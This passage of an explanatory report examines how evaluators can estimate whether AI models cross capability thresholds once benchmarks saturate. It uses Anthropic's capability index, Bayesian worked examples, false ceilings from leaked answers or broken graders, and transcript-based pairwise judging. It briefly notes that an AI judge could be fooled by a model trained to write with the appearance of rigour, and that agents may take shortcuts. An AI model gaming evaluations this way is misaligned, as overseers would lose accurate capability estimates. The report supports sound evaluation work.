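Scores from different cards should not be compared directly, because Anthropic updates the benchmarks and refits every model each time. Between June and September, the estimate for Mythos 5 fell by 1.8 points without any change in the model. Comparing Mythos 5.1's September score with Mythos 5's June score gives an improvement of only 0.7 points, while the September fit gives 2.5. The set of benchmarks can also be narrow. Anthropic used only 11 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and gave it a score of 155.5. On the same 11, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a score of 157 on the public index,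 but the two scales share too few benchmarks and models to be compared directly.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic uses the AECI to check whether its progress is speeding up. It takes the models that set a new high score for the company when they appeared, divides them into an early and a late period, and fits a line to each. The slope ratio is the late line's slope divided by the early line's. With Mythos Preview included, the ratio ranged from 1.86 when the periods were split at Opus 4.5 to 4.3 when they were split at Opus 4.6, which was released only two months before Mythos Preview.

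A single jump can produce a range like this without any lasting change in pace. Suppose that capability normally rises by 14 points a year and that the newest model is 6 points above the trend. A line from a model on the trend to the newest one has these slopes:

| Time between the two models | Slope per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50 points | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months | 30 points | 2.1 |
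| 12 months | 20 points | 1.4 |

The jump is the same size in every row, but the ratio is larger for shorter periods because the jump is spread over less time. A ratio of 4.3 over two months is therefore weak evidence that progress will continue at 4.3 times the old rate.

Anthropic tested the result in several ways, such as removing groups of benchmarks or models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared. It concluded that the upward bend was real but that its size varied significantly with the data and methods. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

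Ho and colleagues had already tested a similar method on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also gave a positive result in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. Even if it detected every real acceleration, a positive result would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6. Anthropic's procedure is different and may have a different error rate, but the simulations are a good reason not to rely on one positive result.

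Anthropic attributes the bend to specific advances by human researchers. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that they had received no significant help from the AI models of the time, though Anthropic admits it can substantiate little of this in public. It adds that any AI help reflected in the slope leading up to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, since any acceleration caused by Mythos Preview itself would show up in later ones.

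#### What later models showed

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was close to the old trend. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above the line, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.8 was also on the trend.

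These two results show only that the Opus models had continued to improve at about the old rate. They don't show that the jump was temporary, because both models were weaker than Mythos Preview and belonged to a different line. Opus 4.7 also came out too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview's help.

Mythos 5 was a better test because it advanced the frontier. In the June fit, it was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview, which was two months older. The difference would have been about 2.3 points at the old rate, 4.7 at twice that rate, and about 10 at 4.3 times that rate. Mythos 5.1, released roughly three months after Mythos 5, gained another 2.5 points, less than the 3.4 expected at the old rate. Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview's jump was "a one-time event that shifted the entire trend line upward".

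The point estimates support that conclusion. A sustained pace of 4.3 times the old rate would have put Mythos 5 around 169, well above its interval. But the intervals are too wide to rule out a smaller acceleration, such as 1.5 times the old rate. In July, Opus 5 also became the first Opus model to score above the old trend, which is some evidence in the other direction. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive".

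### How far to rely on continuity

When a test has saturated, a safety judgment may rest mostly on the assumption that a new model is only somewhat better than the last one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt acknowledged this when he read Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. He agreed that the model was very likely below the thresholds for automated research, but he would have been much less sure from the system card alone, because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. He also relied on some continuity with earlier models, Opus 4.5 not being a large scale-up, METR's time horizons, and considerations that were hard to spell out.

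Mythos Preview shows how such an assumption can fail. It was the only clear jump among roughly ten of Anthropic's leading models, a tiny sample but enough to show that the risk isn't negligible. The jump was also limited. If time horizons double about every four months and follow the index, being five months ahead multiplies the expected horizon by about 2.4. In the earlier example, that would raise the next model's horizon from 30 hours to about 73, still short of the 128-hour threshold. If the forecast had been 60 hours, the same jump would have carried the model past it. Continuity therefore justifies confidence only when the threshold is further from the forecast than the largest plausible jump.

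Some evidence suggests that averages over many benchmarks rarely move by much more than this. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend as of September 2024 in a straight line. They deliberately chose the worst possible date for a forecast, just before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the line underestimated the following year's progress only slightly.

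A developer can use the argument better than an outsider can. Greenblatt had to assume that Opus 4.5 was not a large scale-up, whereas Anthropic knew how it had trained the model. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview suggested to Anthropic that the model would be unusually capable, and it held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. Outsiders did not see those signs, and they could not have learned from a saturated test that the model was unusually capable.

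An average can also stay on trend while one skill improves faster than the trend. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Anthropic's other recent models at training a small language model quickly, and called this consistent with an above-trend increase in some abilities relevant to AI research. The model was still below expert level on METR's two tasks that required the most judgment. METR suspects that skills like fast model training are not enough to automate AI research. If that is wrong, a model could approach the threshold without another jump in the overall index.

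## Calculating how far a ceiling should raise the probability

The easiest case to calculate is a sharp ceiling, where every model at or above some level c gets a perfect score and every weaker model falls short. A perfect score then shows that θ is at least c and nothing else. Since any model above the threshold T is also above c, Bayes' rule reduces to one division:

P(θ ≥ T | perfect score) = P(θ ≥ T) / P(θ ≥ c)

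The evaluator sets the probability of every capability level below the ceiling, c, to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100 percent. If 10 percent of the prior probability lies above the threshold and 40 percent lies above the ceiling, the posterior probability that the model is above the threshold is 10/40, or 25 percent.

The probability therefore rises by a factor of 1/P(θ ≥ c), which depends only on how likely the perfect score was beforehand. An evaluator who was 90 percent sure that the model would saturate the test can raise a prior of 20 percent to about 22 percent. An evaluator who gave saturation a 10 percent chance multiplies the prior by ten. Real ceilings are not sharp, but a perfect score still cannot multiply the prior by more than one divided by the probability of that score, because even a model far above the threshold has at most a 100 percent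 chance of a perfect score.

Going further requires a prior over all capability levels. A common choice is a normal distribution (a bell curve) on the doubling scale. With a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, the evaluator gives a probability of about two-thirds that the true level is within a factor of 2.8 of the central estimate. If the threshold is two doublings above the ceiling, say 64 hours and 16 hours, the results are:

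| Centre of the prior | Above the threshold, before | Chance of reaching the ceiling | Above the threshold, after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hours (the threshold) | 50% | 91% | 55% | 1.1 times |
| 16 hours (the ceiling) | 9% | 50% | 18% | 2 times |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 4% | 11 times |

The evaluator in the last row is the most surprised and revises the most, but still ends up with the lowest probability. In this calculation, testers who are astonished by a model's perfect score had expected a weak model, and now think it is probably a little above the ceiling. Readers may mistake their astonishment for a sign that the model is probably dangerous.

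### How wide the prior should be

The standard deviation matters as much as the centre. With the prior centred on the ceiling, every evaluator gives the perfect score a 50 percent chance, so seeing one doubles their probability, but the starting probability varies greatly with the standard deviation. The posterior is 0.8 percent for a standard deviation of 0.75 doublings, 18 percent for 1.5 doublings, and 50 percent for 3 doublings.

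A note on the limits of time horizons (METR, January 2026) gives some idea of a realistic width for the prior. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models near the end of the task suite. If those are 95 percent intervals, a factor of two corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. A prior for an untested model should be wider, because METR's error bars are for models it has already tested and the prior also has to allow for errors in the forecast.

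A forecast by Cotra shows how little a ceiling can raise the probability when the prior is too narrow. In January 2026, she predicted the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. A normal curve that fits those figures has a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings and gives a 0.7 percent probability of a horizon above 100 hours. If the best model at the end of the year had saturated a test with a sharp ceiling at 16 hours, the formula would have raised that probability to 0.9 percent.

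By early March, Cotra's best guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. A ceiling at 16 hours could not have moved her estimate that far if she had kept her original curve. She changed the curve because Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours by February and because AI agents had completed some very well-specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Her January median had come from extending the long-run trend and adding a little for possible acceleration, which is a sensible way to choose a centre, but she made a larger mistake in setting the spread around it too narrow.

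### The part of the prior beyond the ceiling

After a sharp ceiling, only the part of the prior above c is left, and the score has no effect on its shape. Imagine two evaluators who both give a model a 30 percent chance of reaching 16 hours. They disagree about how far above 16 hours it would be if it got there. Both use an exponential tail, in which the probability falls by a constant fraction with each further doubling, but one expects the model to exceed the ceiling by one doubling on average and the other by two. The chance that the model is at least two doublings above the ceiling is e^(−2/m), where m is the average:

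| Average distance above the ceiling | Above the threshold, before | Above the threshold, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 4% | 14% |
| 2 doublings | 11% | 37% |

The two evaluators predicted the perfect score equally well, so it is not evidence for either tail over the other. Running more models through this test will never settle their disagreement about models above 16 hours. They would need harder tasks or some other kind of evidence.

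The shape of the tail matters more for more distant thresholds. Under the normal prior centred on the ceiling, models that exceed the ceiling do so by about 1.2 doublings on average. For a threshold two doublings above the ceiling, an exponential tail with the same average gives a posterior of 19 percent, compared with 18 percent for the normal. For a threshold four doublings above, the exponential gives 3.5 percent and the normal 0.8 percent. Few people have firm opinions about the shape of a distribution that far out, so a posterior for a distant threshold could be wrong by a factor of four or five.

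A surprising perfect score is evidence about how wide the prior should have been. Suppose the evaluator who centred the prior on 4 hours was unsure whether the standard deviation should be 1.5 doublings or 3, and considered the two equally likely. A perfect score has a 9 percent chance under the narrow prior and a 25 percent chance under the wide one. The score therefore raises the probability of the wide prior from 50 percent to 73 percent, and the probability that the model is above the threshold from 5 percent to 28 percent. For the evaluator who was certain of the narrow prior, the probability of being above the threshold rose from 0.4 percent to only 4 percent. A surprised evaluator should therefore ask whether the prior was too confident before concluding that the model is barely above the ceiling.

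Past data cannot always show which tail is right. Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fits four trend shapes to METR's results and finds that all four fit about equally well. The four shapes give very different forecasts, so each would supply a different tail. The differences presumably grow with the length of the forecast, so they matter less for a model due next month than for one due in two years.

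### A worked example with six levels

Most real tests have a gradual ceiling, where weaker models sometimes get a perfect score and stronger ones sometimes miss it. This makes the calculation a little longer, but an evaluator can still do it by hand with a few separate levels instead of a continuous curve.

In this example, a model's level is 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 hours, and the threshold is 64 hours. The hardest tasks take 16 hours, roughly the limit of reliable measurement with METR's January 2026 suite. The arithmetic depends only on the number of doublings between the ceiling and the threshold, so it also works for suites with longer tasks, such as the newer one from Kinniment and colleagues. As before, the chance of passing one task is given by the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the number of doublings by which the model's level exceeds 16 hours. Results on the five tasks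 are independent.

| Level | Prior | Chance of one pass | Prior × one pass | Chance of five passes | Prior × five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 10% | 12% | 0.012 | 0.002% | 0.0000 |
| 8 hours | 25% | 27% | 0.067 | 0.1% | 0.0004 |
| 16 hours | 30% | 50% | 0.150 | 3% | 0.0094 |
| 32 hours | 20% | 73% | 0.146 | 21% | 0.0418 |
| 64 hours | 10% | 88% | 0.088 | 53% | 0.0530 |
| 128 hours | 5% | 95% | 0.048 | 78% | 0.0392 |
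| Total | 100% | | 0.511 | | 0.1437 |

Each total is the overall chance of the result. To get the posterior, the evaluator adds the products for 64 and 128 hours and divides by the total. The probability rises from a prior of 15 percent to 27 percent after one pass (0.136/0.511) and 64 percent after five passes (0.0922/0.1437).

A sharp ceiling at 16 hours would have given a probability of 15/65, or 23 percent, since 65 percent of the prior is at 16 hours or above. Five passes on a gradual curve give a much higher probability because a model at exactly 16 hours fails half of these tasks and would very rarely pass five in a row. This further increase depends on the logistic curve's link between reliability on 16-hour tasks and ability on longer ones.

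The probability starts at 15 percent and rises with each pass, to 27, 38, 48, 57 and then 64 percent. Each pass also changes which levels below the threshold are still plausible. After four passes, a level of 4 or 8 hours is very unlikely, and most of the remaining probability below the threshold is at 32 hours. A 32-hour model has a 73 percent chance of passing the fifth task too, so the fifth pass is weaker evidence than the first. The first pass is about twice as likely for a model above the threshold as for one below, but doubling the odds five times would give 85 percent, which is too high because the later passes are weaker evidence.

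#### Changing the slope

The example uses a slope of 1. The slope that METR (2026) fitted to Opus 4.6 works out at about 0.4 per doubling, and the shared slope that predicted best in its comparison works out at about 0.6. Replacing x with 0.4x or another multiple gives these posteriors after five independent passes:

| Slope | Above the threshold after five passes |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 51% |
| 0.6 | 60% |
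| 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 4 | 44% |

The posterior is highest near a slope of 1 and falls in both directions. When the slope is shallow, weak models pass five tasks by luck more often. When it is steep, luck hardly matters, but a 32-hour model passes almost every 16-hour task, so five passes no longer help distinguish it from a 64-hour model. A cautious evaluator therefore has to try several slopes, not just the steepest or shallowest plausible one. Across METR's fitted slopes, from 0.4 to 0.6, the posterior changes by 9 percentage points.

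#### Allowing for a false ceiling

A model may also get a perfect score because of leaked answers or a broken grader. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of this, whatever the model's capability. The chance of a perfect score at each level becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × (chance of five passes), and the posterior falls from 64 percent to 33 percent.

The fall is so large because a genuine perfect score had only about a 14 percent chance across all levels, so a false one, with a 20 percent chance, is the more likely explanation. After the perfect score, the evaluator should put the probability of a false ceiling at 63 percent.

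The possibility of a false ceiling matters more as tasks are added. After 20 passes in a row, the posterior would be 99 percent if every pass were certain to be genuine. With a 20 percent chance of a false ceiling, it is 23 percent, which is lower than after five passes. Even strong models rarely pass 20 such tasks without a mistake, so a perfect record suggests a false ceiling. This assumes that the false ceiling affects all the tasks at once, as a leaked answer file would.

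An evaluator can guard against a false ceiling by reading the attempts to check how the model passed. If this reduces the chance of a false ceiling from 20 percent to 5 percent, the posterior after five passes rises from 33 percent to 51 percent. If the chance falls to 1 percent, the posterior is 61 percent, close to the figure for a sound test. A few hours of reading can therefore matter more than several additional tasks.

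### Why five correlated tasks can count as little more than one

The example multiplies the five chances together, which assumes that the tasks are independent. If the tasks resemble one another, later passes add less evidence, and the posterior has to be calculated differently.

Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model for correlated results, and Nguyen and Fithian use it for an AI system's repeated attempts at one task. If a model has a chance p of passing a single task and the correlation between results is ρ, its chance of passing another task after k passes in a row is:

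(p(1 − ρ) + kρ) / (1 − ρ + kρ)

With ρ = 0.8, a 16-hour model has a 50 percent chance of passing the first task and, if it passes, a 90 percent chance of passing the second. For a 64-hour model, the chances are 88 and 98 percent. The first pass is 1.76 times as likely for the 64-hour model, which is useful evidence. Given a first pass, the second is only 1.08 times as likely, because either model will probably pass the rest of these tasks once it has passed one.

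For the six-level example, different correlations give these results after five passes:

| Correlation between tasks | Above the threshold after five passes |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 30% |
| 1 | 27% |

If the correlation is 1, the last four tasks add no information. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same limit for ordinary benchmark scores.

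A quicker method uses the effective number of tasks, which is 5/3 at a correlation of 0.5, as the exponent in place of 5. This gives 34 percent, compared with 37 percent from the full calculation. Kaur calls the shortcut a first-order heuristic, and it is accurate enough here because nobody knows the correlation to within a few hundredths.

Most evidence on the size of these correlations comes from other kinds of test. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined AI models that each judged the same answers ten times. In the main comparison, the ten judgments gave as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. For the model with the most correlated judgments, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise this effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. Results on five different tasks should be less correlated than ten judgments of one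 answer, but *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) finds dependence between different prompts too. It concludes that the usual methods overestimate the number of independent samples in widely used benchmarks.

Human testers can overcount in the same way. If an expert tries a hundred attacks on a model, each informed by the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different tester or random seed and no shared information.

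### Priors that a trend might supply

The prior often comes from a forecast based on earlier models. The table below repeats the calculation for two other forecasts. The lower one gives the six levels probabilities of 30, 35, 20, 10, 4 and 1 percent, for a total of 5 percent at or above the threshold. The higher one gives them 2, 8, 20, 30, 25 and 15 percent, for a total of 40 percent at or above the threshold. The middle column shows the original example.

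| Evidence | Prior of 5% | Prior of 15% | Prior of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 13% | 27% | 51% |
| Five independent passes | 51% | 64% | 78% |
| Five passes, slope of 0.4 | 33% | 51% | 72% |
| Five passes, correlation of 0.8 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Five passes, 20% chance of a false ceiling | 14% | 33% | 62% |
| Five passes, slope of 0.4 and 20% chance of a false ceiling | 8% | 22% | 50% |

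The average levels in the three forecasts are roughly one doubling apart. If time horizons double about every four months, as on METR's earlier plot, each step between columns corresponds to a forecast error of about four months. Trends rarely predict a single model's level more accurately than that, so a careful evaluator would report results for more than one column.

Five independent passes narrow the gap between the three evaluators' odds that the model is above the threshold from a factor of almost 13 to about 3.4. The evaluator with the lowest prior revises the most, because that evaluator expects most models below the threshold to be at only 4 or 8 hours.

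The test features that matter most are the correlation between tasks and the chance of a false ceiling. Either can cut the middle figure from 64 percent to about a third or less, while lowering the slope to 0.4 still leaves 51 percent. When a test is weak in one of these ways, the prior matters most. With a correlation of 0.8, the three evaluators end up at 15, 30 and 55 percent, not far above where they started. Many saturated tests probably have these weaknesses, since their tasks resemble one another and their answers have had time to leak. For such a test, an evaluator usually gains more from improving the forecast and checking the passes than from refining the curve.

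#### Where the threshold lies

All these figures assume a threshold of 64 hours. If the threshold were 32 hours, the middle prior would put a 35 percent probability at or above it, and five independent passes would raise this to 93 percent. At 128 hours, the prior would be 5 percent and the posterior 27 percent. Doubling the threshold therefore lowers the posterior about as much as a perfect correlation between the tasks would, because it changes both the prior and the distance between the threshold and the hardest tasks.

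A threshold defined in words, such as the ability to replace a company's research staff, could easily be off by a doubling or more. The task lengths could also be off by a doubling. If METR's testers took 2.3 times as long as typical professionals (about 1.2 doublings), which ErnestScribbler considered possible, a task labelled as 16 hours would take a typical professional only about 7. A threshold of 64 hours of typical professional work would then be more than three doublings beyond the ceiling, rather than two.

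#### When the exact figure matters

Whether a developer needs to know if the probability is 27 percent or 64 percent depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Kaur's rule is to release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1/L, where L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. The same rule applies to stronger safeguards. If wrongly leaving them out is 100 times as bad as wrongly adding them, the developer should add them whenever the probability of being above the threshold exceeds about 1 percent.

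All three priors and every figure in the table above are higher than that cut-off, so such a developer should have had the stronger safeguards ready before running the test. Only poor results could have justified leaving them out. With the middle prior, missing a perfect score would have left the probability at 7 percent, while failing all five independent tasks would have brought it far below 1 percent. A developer who considers the two mistakes about equally bad has a cut-off of 50 percent. For that developer, the decision depends on whether the results amount to one effective pass or five, so the correlation between the tasks is worth estimating carefully.

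## Information left in tasks that a model always solves

The calculations so far use only whether the model passed each task. Two models might both pass a task by repairing the same software fault, one in three steps and the other after forty failed attempts. Once they pass every task, their scores are identical, but comparing how they worked may still reveal which is better.

The transcript of an attempt contains the model's reasoning (the text it writes while working out what to do), its messages to the user, and its tool use, such as the commands it runs and their output. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, describes an experiment on whether transcripts of solved tasks show how capable a model is.

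### Simulating saturation with past models

When a test has really saturated, estimates of a model's capability can't be checked against a known true value. The researchers therefore simulated saturation with models whose results on harder tasks they could measure. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group (the reference models) to estimate the capability of the next group (the target models). They counted a task as saturated if the three most capable reference models all solved it. They then used the target models' results on the remaining, harder tasks to determine their true capability on a scale from item response theory.

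The estimates could use only transcripts of saturated tasks that the model had solved, from a sample of up to 100 tasks per domain. The main experiment had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, and covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. All 16 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because commercial developers usually hide their models' reasoning.

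The researchers compared four ways of using the transcripts with a baseline that ignores them:

| Method | Basis of the estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Average capability of the reference models | 1.37 |
| Text statistics | Length, hedging words, number of tool calls and similar counts | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | A list of numbers that summarises each transcript's content | 1.01 |
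| Absolute scoring | An AI judge's rating of one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | An AI judge's choice between two transcripts | 0.26 |

In pairwise judging, the judge reads two correct solutions to the same task and decides which came from the more capable model. It does this twice, with the order reversed, because AI judges can favour whichever solution comes first. If the judge prefers the new model in w of n comparisons with a reference model, the estimate of the new model's level is:

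θ(new) = θ(reference) + (1/k) · ln((w + 1)/(n − w + 1))

The number k measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in capability, and the researchers estimated it from comparisons between reference models. Suppose that k is 1.5 and the judge prefers the new model in 80 of 100 comparisons. Adding 1 to each count gives 81 and 21. The logarithm of 81/21 is 1.35, and dividing by k puts the new model 0.9 units above the reference model. Without the added 1s, the estimate would be infinite if the judge preferred the new model every time, which is the same problem that a perfect score causes. The final estimate is a weighted average over many reference models and benchmarks, together with a prior centred on the reference models.

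Pairwise judging had about a fifth of the baseline's squared error, with a typical error of about 0.5 units compared with 1.2. The average coding model in the early 2026 group was about one unit above the average from late 2025, so half a unit is roughly three months of progress. The other three methods also had lower errors than the baseline, but none was significantly better once the researchers also penalised confident mistakes. With that penalty, pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

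The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that new models are no better than those of the previous half-year. A fairer comparison is a forecast that each group of models will improve on the previous group by as much as that group improved on its own predecessor. A rough calculation from the study's published capability levels suggests that this forecast would have removed 75 to 90 percent of the baseline's squared error for early 2026 in science, coding and cybersecurity. Pairwise judging removed 44 percent in science, 88 percent in cybersecurity and 93 percent in coding. In mathematics, where progress slowed, both methods would have done worse than the baseline.

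The trend may therefore already tell an evaluator much of what the judge detected. But a trend predicts the same level for every new model, so it cannot identify one that is unusually strong for its date, as Mythos Preview was. Pairwise judging might identify such a model, because its error, unlike those of the other methods, did not grow when the target model was further above the best reference model.

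### Which parts of a transcript matter

The researchers removed parts of the transcripts to see which ones the judge needed. In mathematics and coding, the judge could do without any one third of the transcript. In cybersecurity, the last third mattered most, and it was the only third that let the judge beat the baseline by itself.

Removing the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Removing the tool use raised it from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding, although tool use made up about half of the text in both. Removing the models' messages to the user made no significant difference in any domain.

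Outsiders often cannot see the reasoning of the most capable commercial models, which is a problem because the reasoning is important. The researchers tested six of these models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with all models' reasoning hidden. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six, so an outside evaluator could learn something from what remains visible, at least in coding.

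One example shows why the judge's explanations need checking. Two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a quantum system. The weaker one recalled the standard result in a few lines, and the stronger one derived it at about three times the length. The judge preferred the derivation whichever solution came first and praised its rigour, but missed a false statement in it about a sum of squares. When it rated the two solutions separately, it gave both a 6. Length alone cannot explain the pairwise results, because the text statistics included length and did much worse. But a judge that rewards the appearance of rigour could be fooled by a model trained to write that way.

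### Failures on new kinds of model

The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. None of the reference models from late 2024 worked through problems at length as these did, and the judge was one of those older models. In mathematics, the method's estimates for five reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Across all eight, pairwise judging did slightly worse than ignoring the transcripts.

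Unfamiliar text was at most part of the reason. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the error for the five models fell only to 3.37, which was not a statistically significant change. The text statistics did far worse, with an error of 578 in mathematics, presumably because the formula had to extrapolate from much shorter transcripts.

This failure is especially serious for safety decisions because the method underestimated a group of models just as their mathematical ability rose sharply, and results from the late 2024 models could not have revealed the problem. Pairwise judging had handled models well when they were better than the reference models but worked in a similar way, and it failed when models began to work differently. It did not beat the baseline in four of the ten combinations of half-year and domain that the researchers tested in science and mathematics.

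A real ceiling can also be stricter than the simulated one in the main experiment, where weaker models could still fail some of the saturated tasks. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only tasks that every reference and target model in the period had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19 to 49 percent of the baseline's. By field, it was 19 percent in coding, 40 percent in cybersecurity, 81 percent in mathematics and 118 percent in science. The likely reason is that working solutions to a long coding task can differ in quality, while two correct answers to a short science question can look much the same. Pairwise judging therefore looks more promising for tests of software engineering and hacking than for multiple-choice tests of biology.

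Adding tasks doesn't reliably improve the estimates, and in some cases it made them worse because the judge's bias was the same on each task. The calibration also goes out of date quickly. When the researchers estimated the science ability of early 2026 models, the error was 0.25 with reference models from the previous half-year and 10.39 with models from 2023. The reference models therefore have to be replaced regularly, and the capability of each new one has to be measured on tasks that are hard enough. Transcripts can extend the useful life of a saturated test by only a generation or so.

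Using this method to compare the models from one half-year cost between $55 and $105, far less than writing long new tasks and paying skilled people to attempt them, as METR does.

### Scores without an upper limit

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that developers lose information when they retire a benchmark as soon as accuracy on it saturates. Using CORE-Bench Hard, a saturated benchmark, they show that evaluators can still study efficiency, reliability, whether agents take shortcuts, and how much of the result comes from the model rather than its scaffold (the software that gives it tools and manages its work).

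Time and cost can distinguish models with the same pass rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5 on agentic coding benchmarks at roughly half the cost per task. A lower cost alone does not show that a model can do harder tasks, since a developer can also reduce cost with cheaper hardware or a smaller model. But cost is directly relevant to Anthropic's threshold of replacing its research staff at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five.

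A task can also have an open-ended score, such as the speedup in Anthropic's task of making a computational routine, or kernel, run faster. These are the best speedups for successive models, as Anthropic and its later system card report them:

| Model | Best speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 372 times |
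| Claude Mythos 5 | 431 times |

If the test had only checked for a fourfold speedup, all five models would have had the same result. The two Mythos models had the largest speedups, and they also rank highest on Anthropic's capabilities index.

But Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5, even though METR estimated that its time horizon was more than twice as long. A best score depends partly on luck, and Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late. With an experimental scaffold, the same model reached 427 times, more than double its standard result and higher than Mythos Preview's. Anthropic took this as a sign of "capability overhang", meaning ability that the usual tools don't bring out. An open-ended score is therefore only a lower limit on what a model can do, because a better scaffold might raise it.

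Another of Anthropic's tasks, speeding up the training of a small language model, shows how easily such scores can mislead. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered that earlier attempts had run on different types of processor, which affected the speedups. When it repeated the test on identical hardware, Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 rose from 16 percent to 65 percent. Opus 4.8 then averaged a 33-fold speedup, well below the 51-fold speedup of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, but its transcripts showed that it usually stopped after one round of further improvements, judging the result good enough. Its average therefore reflected its persistence as well as its ability.

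#### From a speedup to a threshold

Even a reliable ranking does not show how close the best model is to the threshold. On Anthropic's conversion into human time, a speedup of 4 times corresponds to one hour, 200 times to eight hours, and 300 times to forty hours. The amount of human time that an extra point of speedup represents therefore depends heavily on where it falls on the scale.

Mythos Preview's 399 is above the last of these marks. If human time kept rising as steeply as it does between 200 and 300, 399 would correspond to about 125 hours. If it rose at the average rate between 4 and 300, 399 would correspond to about 51 hours. The 64-hour threshold from the earlier worked example lies between these estimates. Physical limits on how fast a chip can run a calculation may also cap the results. Mythos 5's small gain, from 399 to 431, could mean that it was only slightly better at this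 work or that both models were close to that cap.

The conversion would also have to carry over from kernels to research in general. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published, METR tentatively suggests that it might not, because tasks with a clear numerical score provide constant feedback, while feedback in much real research is rare and expensive, so researchers need to predict what will work before trying it. Anthropic had stopped running its automated research tasks by then and did not test Mythos 5.1 on them.

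### How these signals change the probability

A transcript estimate or an open-ended score enters the calculation as one more likelihood:

P(θ | perfect score, signal) ∝ P(θ) × P(perfect score | θ) × P(signal | θ, perfect score)

In the example with six capability levels, five independent passes raised the probability of being above the 64-hour threshold from 15 to 64 percent. If a judge then reads the transcripts and estimates the model's level at 32 hours, with a standard error of one doubling, the probability falls to 44 percent. If the judge instead estimates 128 hours, with the same standard error, it rises to 93 percent. The score is perfect in both cases, so the difference comes from the judge's reading of the transcripts.

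Both figures assume that the link between transcripts and capability is the same for this model as for earlier ones. Suppose instead there is a 25 percent chance that the model works in a new way and that its transcripts make it look two doublings weaker than it is. A reading of 32 hours then lowers the probability only to 55 percent. The possibility of a failure like the one in early 2025 therefore cancels about half the reassurance. The published method also includes a prior centred on older models, which an evaluator should remove before adding a prior based on the trend.

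A few harder tasks can directly test an estimate based on transcripts, even when there are too few to measure the model's level precisely. If a model estimated at 32 hours passes several 128-hour tasks, the evaluator should stop relying on the transcript estimate.

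## How developers have judged thresholds after their tests saturated

A developer has to choose a model's safeguards while it is still unsure whether the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that stronger safeguards cost C, whatever the model's true level, and that they would avert a loss of L if the model is above the threshold. If p is the probability that it is above, the expected loss averted is p × L, so the safeguards are worth adding when:

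p > C / L

If the cost is one-twentieth of the loss, a probability of 5 percent is enough. This is Kaur's rule, restated in terms of costs.

A developer using this cut-off would add the safeguards for every combination of forecast and evidence in the six-level example, even though in half of them the model was more likely to be below the threshold than above it.

Each safeguard has its own cut-off, the probability above which it is justified. A filter that blocks dangerous questions has a fairly small downside, so its cut-off is low. The downside of withholding a model from the public might be half as large as the loss it would avert, so the cut-off would be 50 percent. Weaker safeguards have higher cut-offs, and a filter's cut-off doubles if it would prevent only half of the loss.

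A developer can use the same rule to decide whether another test is worth running. If the probability that a model is above the threshold is 27 percent after a saturated test, and the cut-off is 5 percent, the next result would have to be at least seven times as likely from a model below the threshold as from one above it to bring the probability under the cut-off. If the probability is 64 percent, the result would have to be about 34 times as likely. If no available test can give such a result, the developer can add the safeguards and stop testing.

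### Safeguards without proof of the capability

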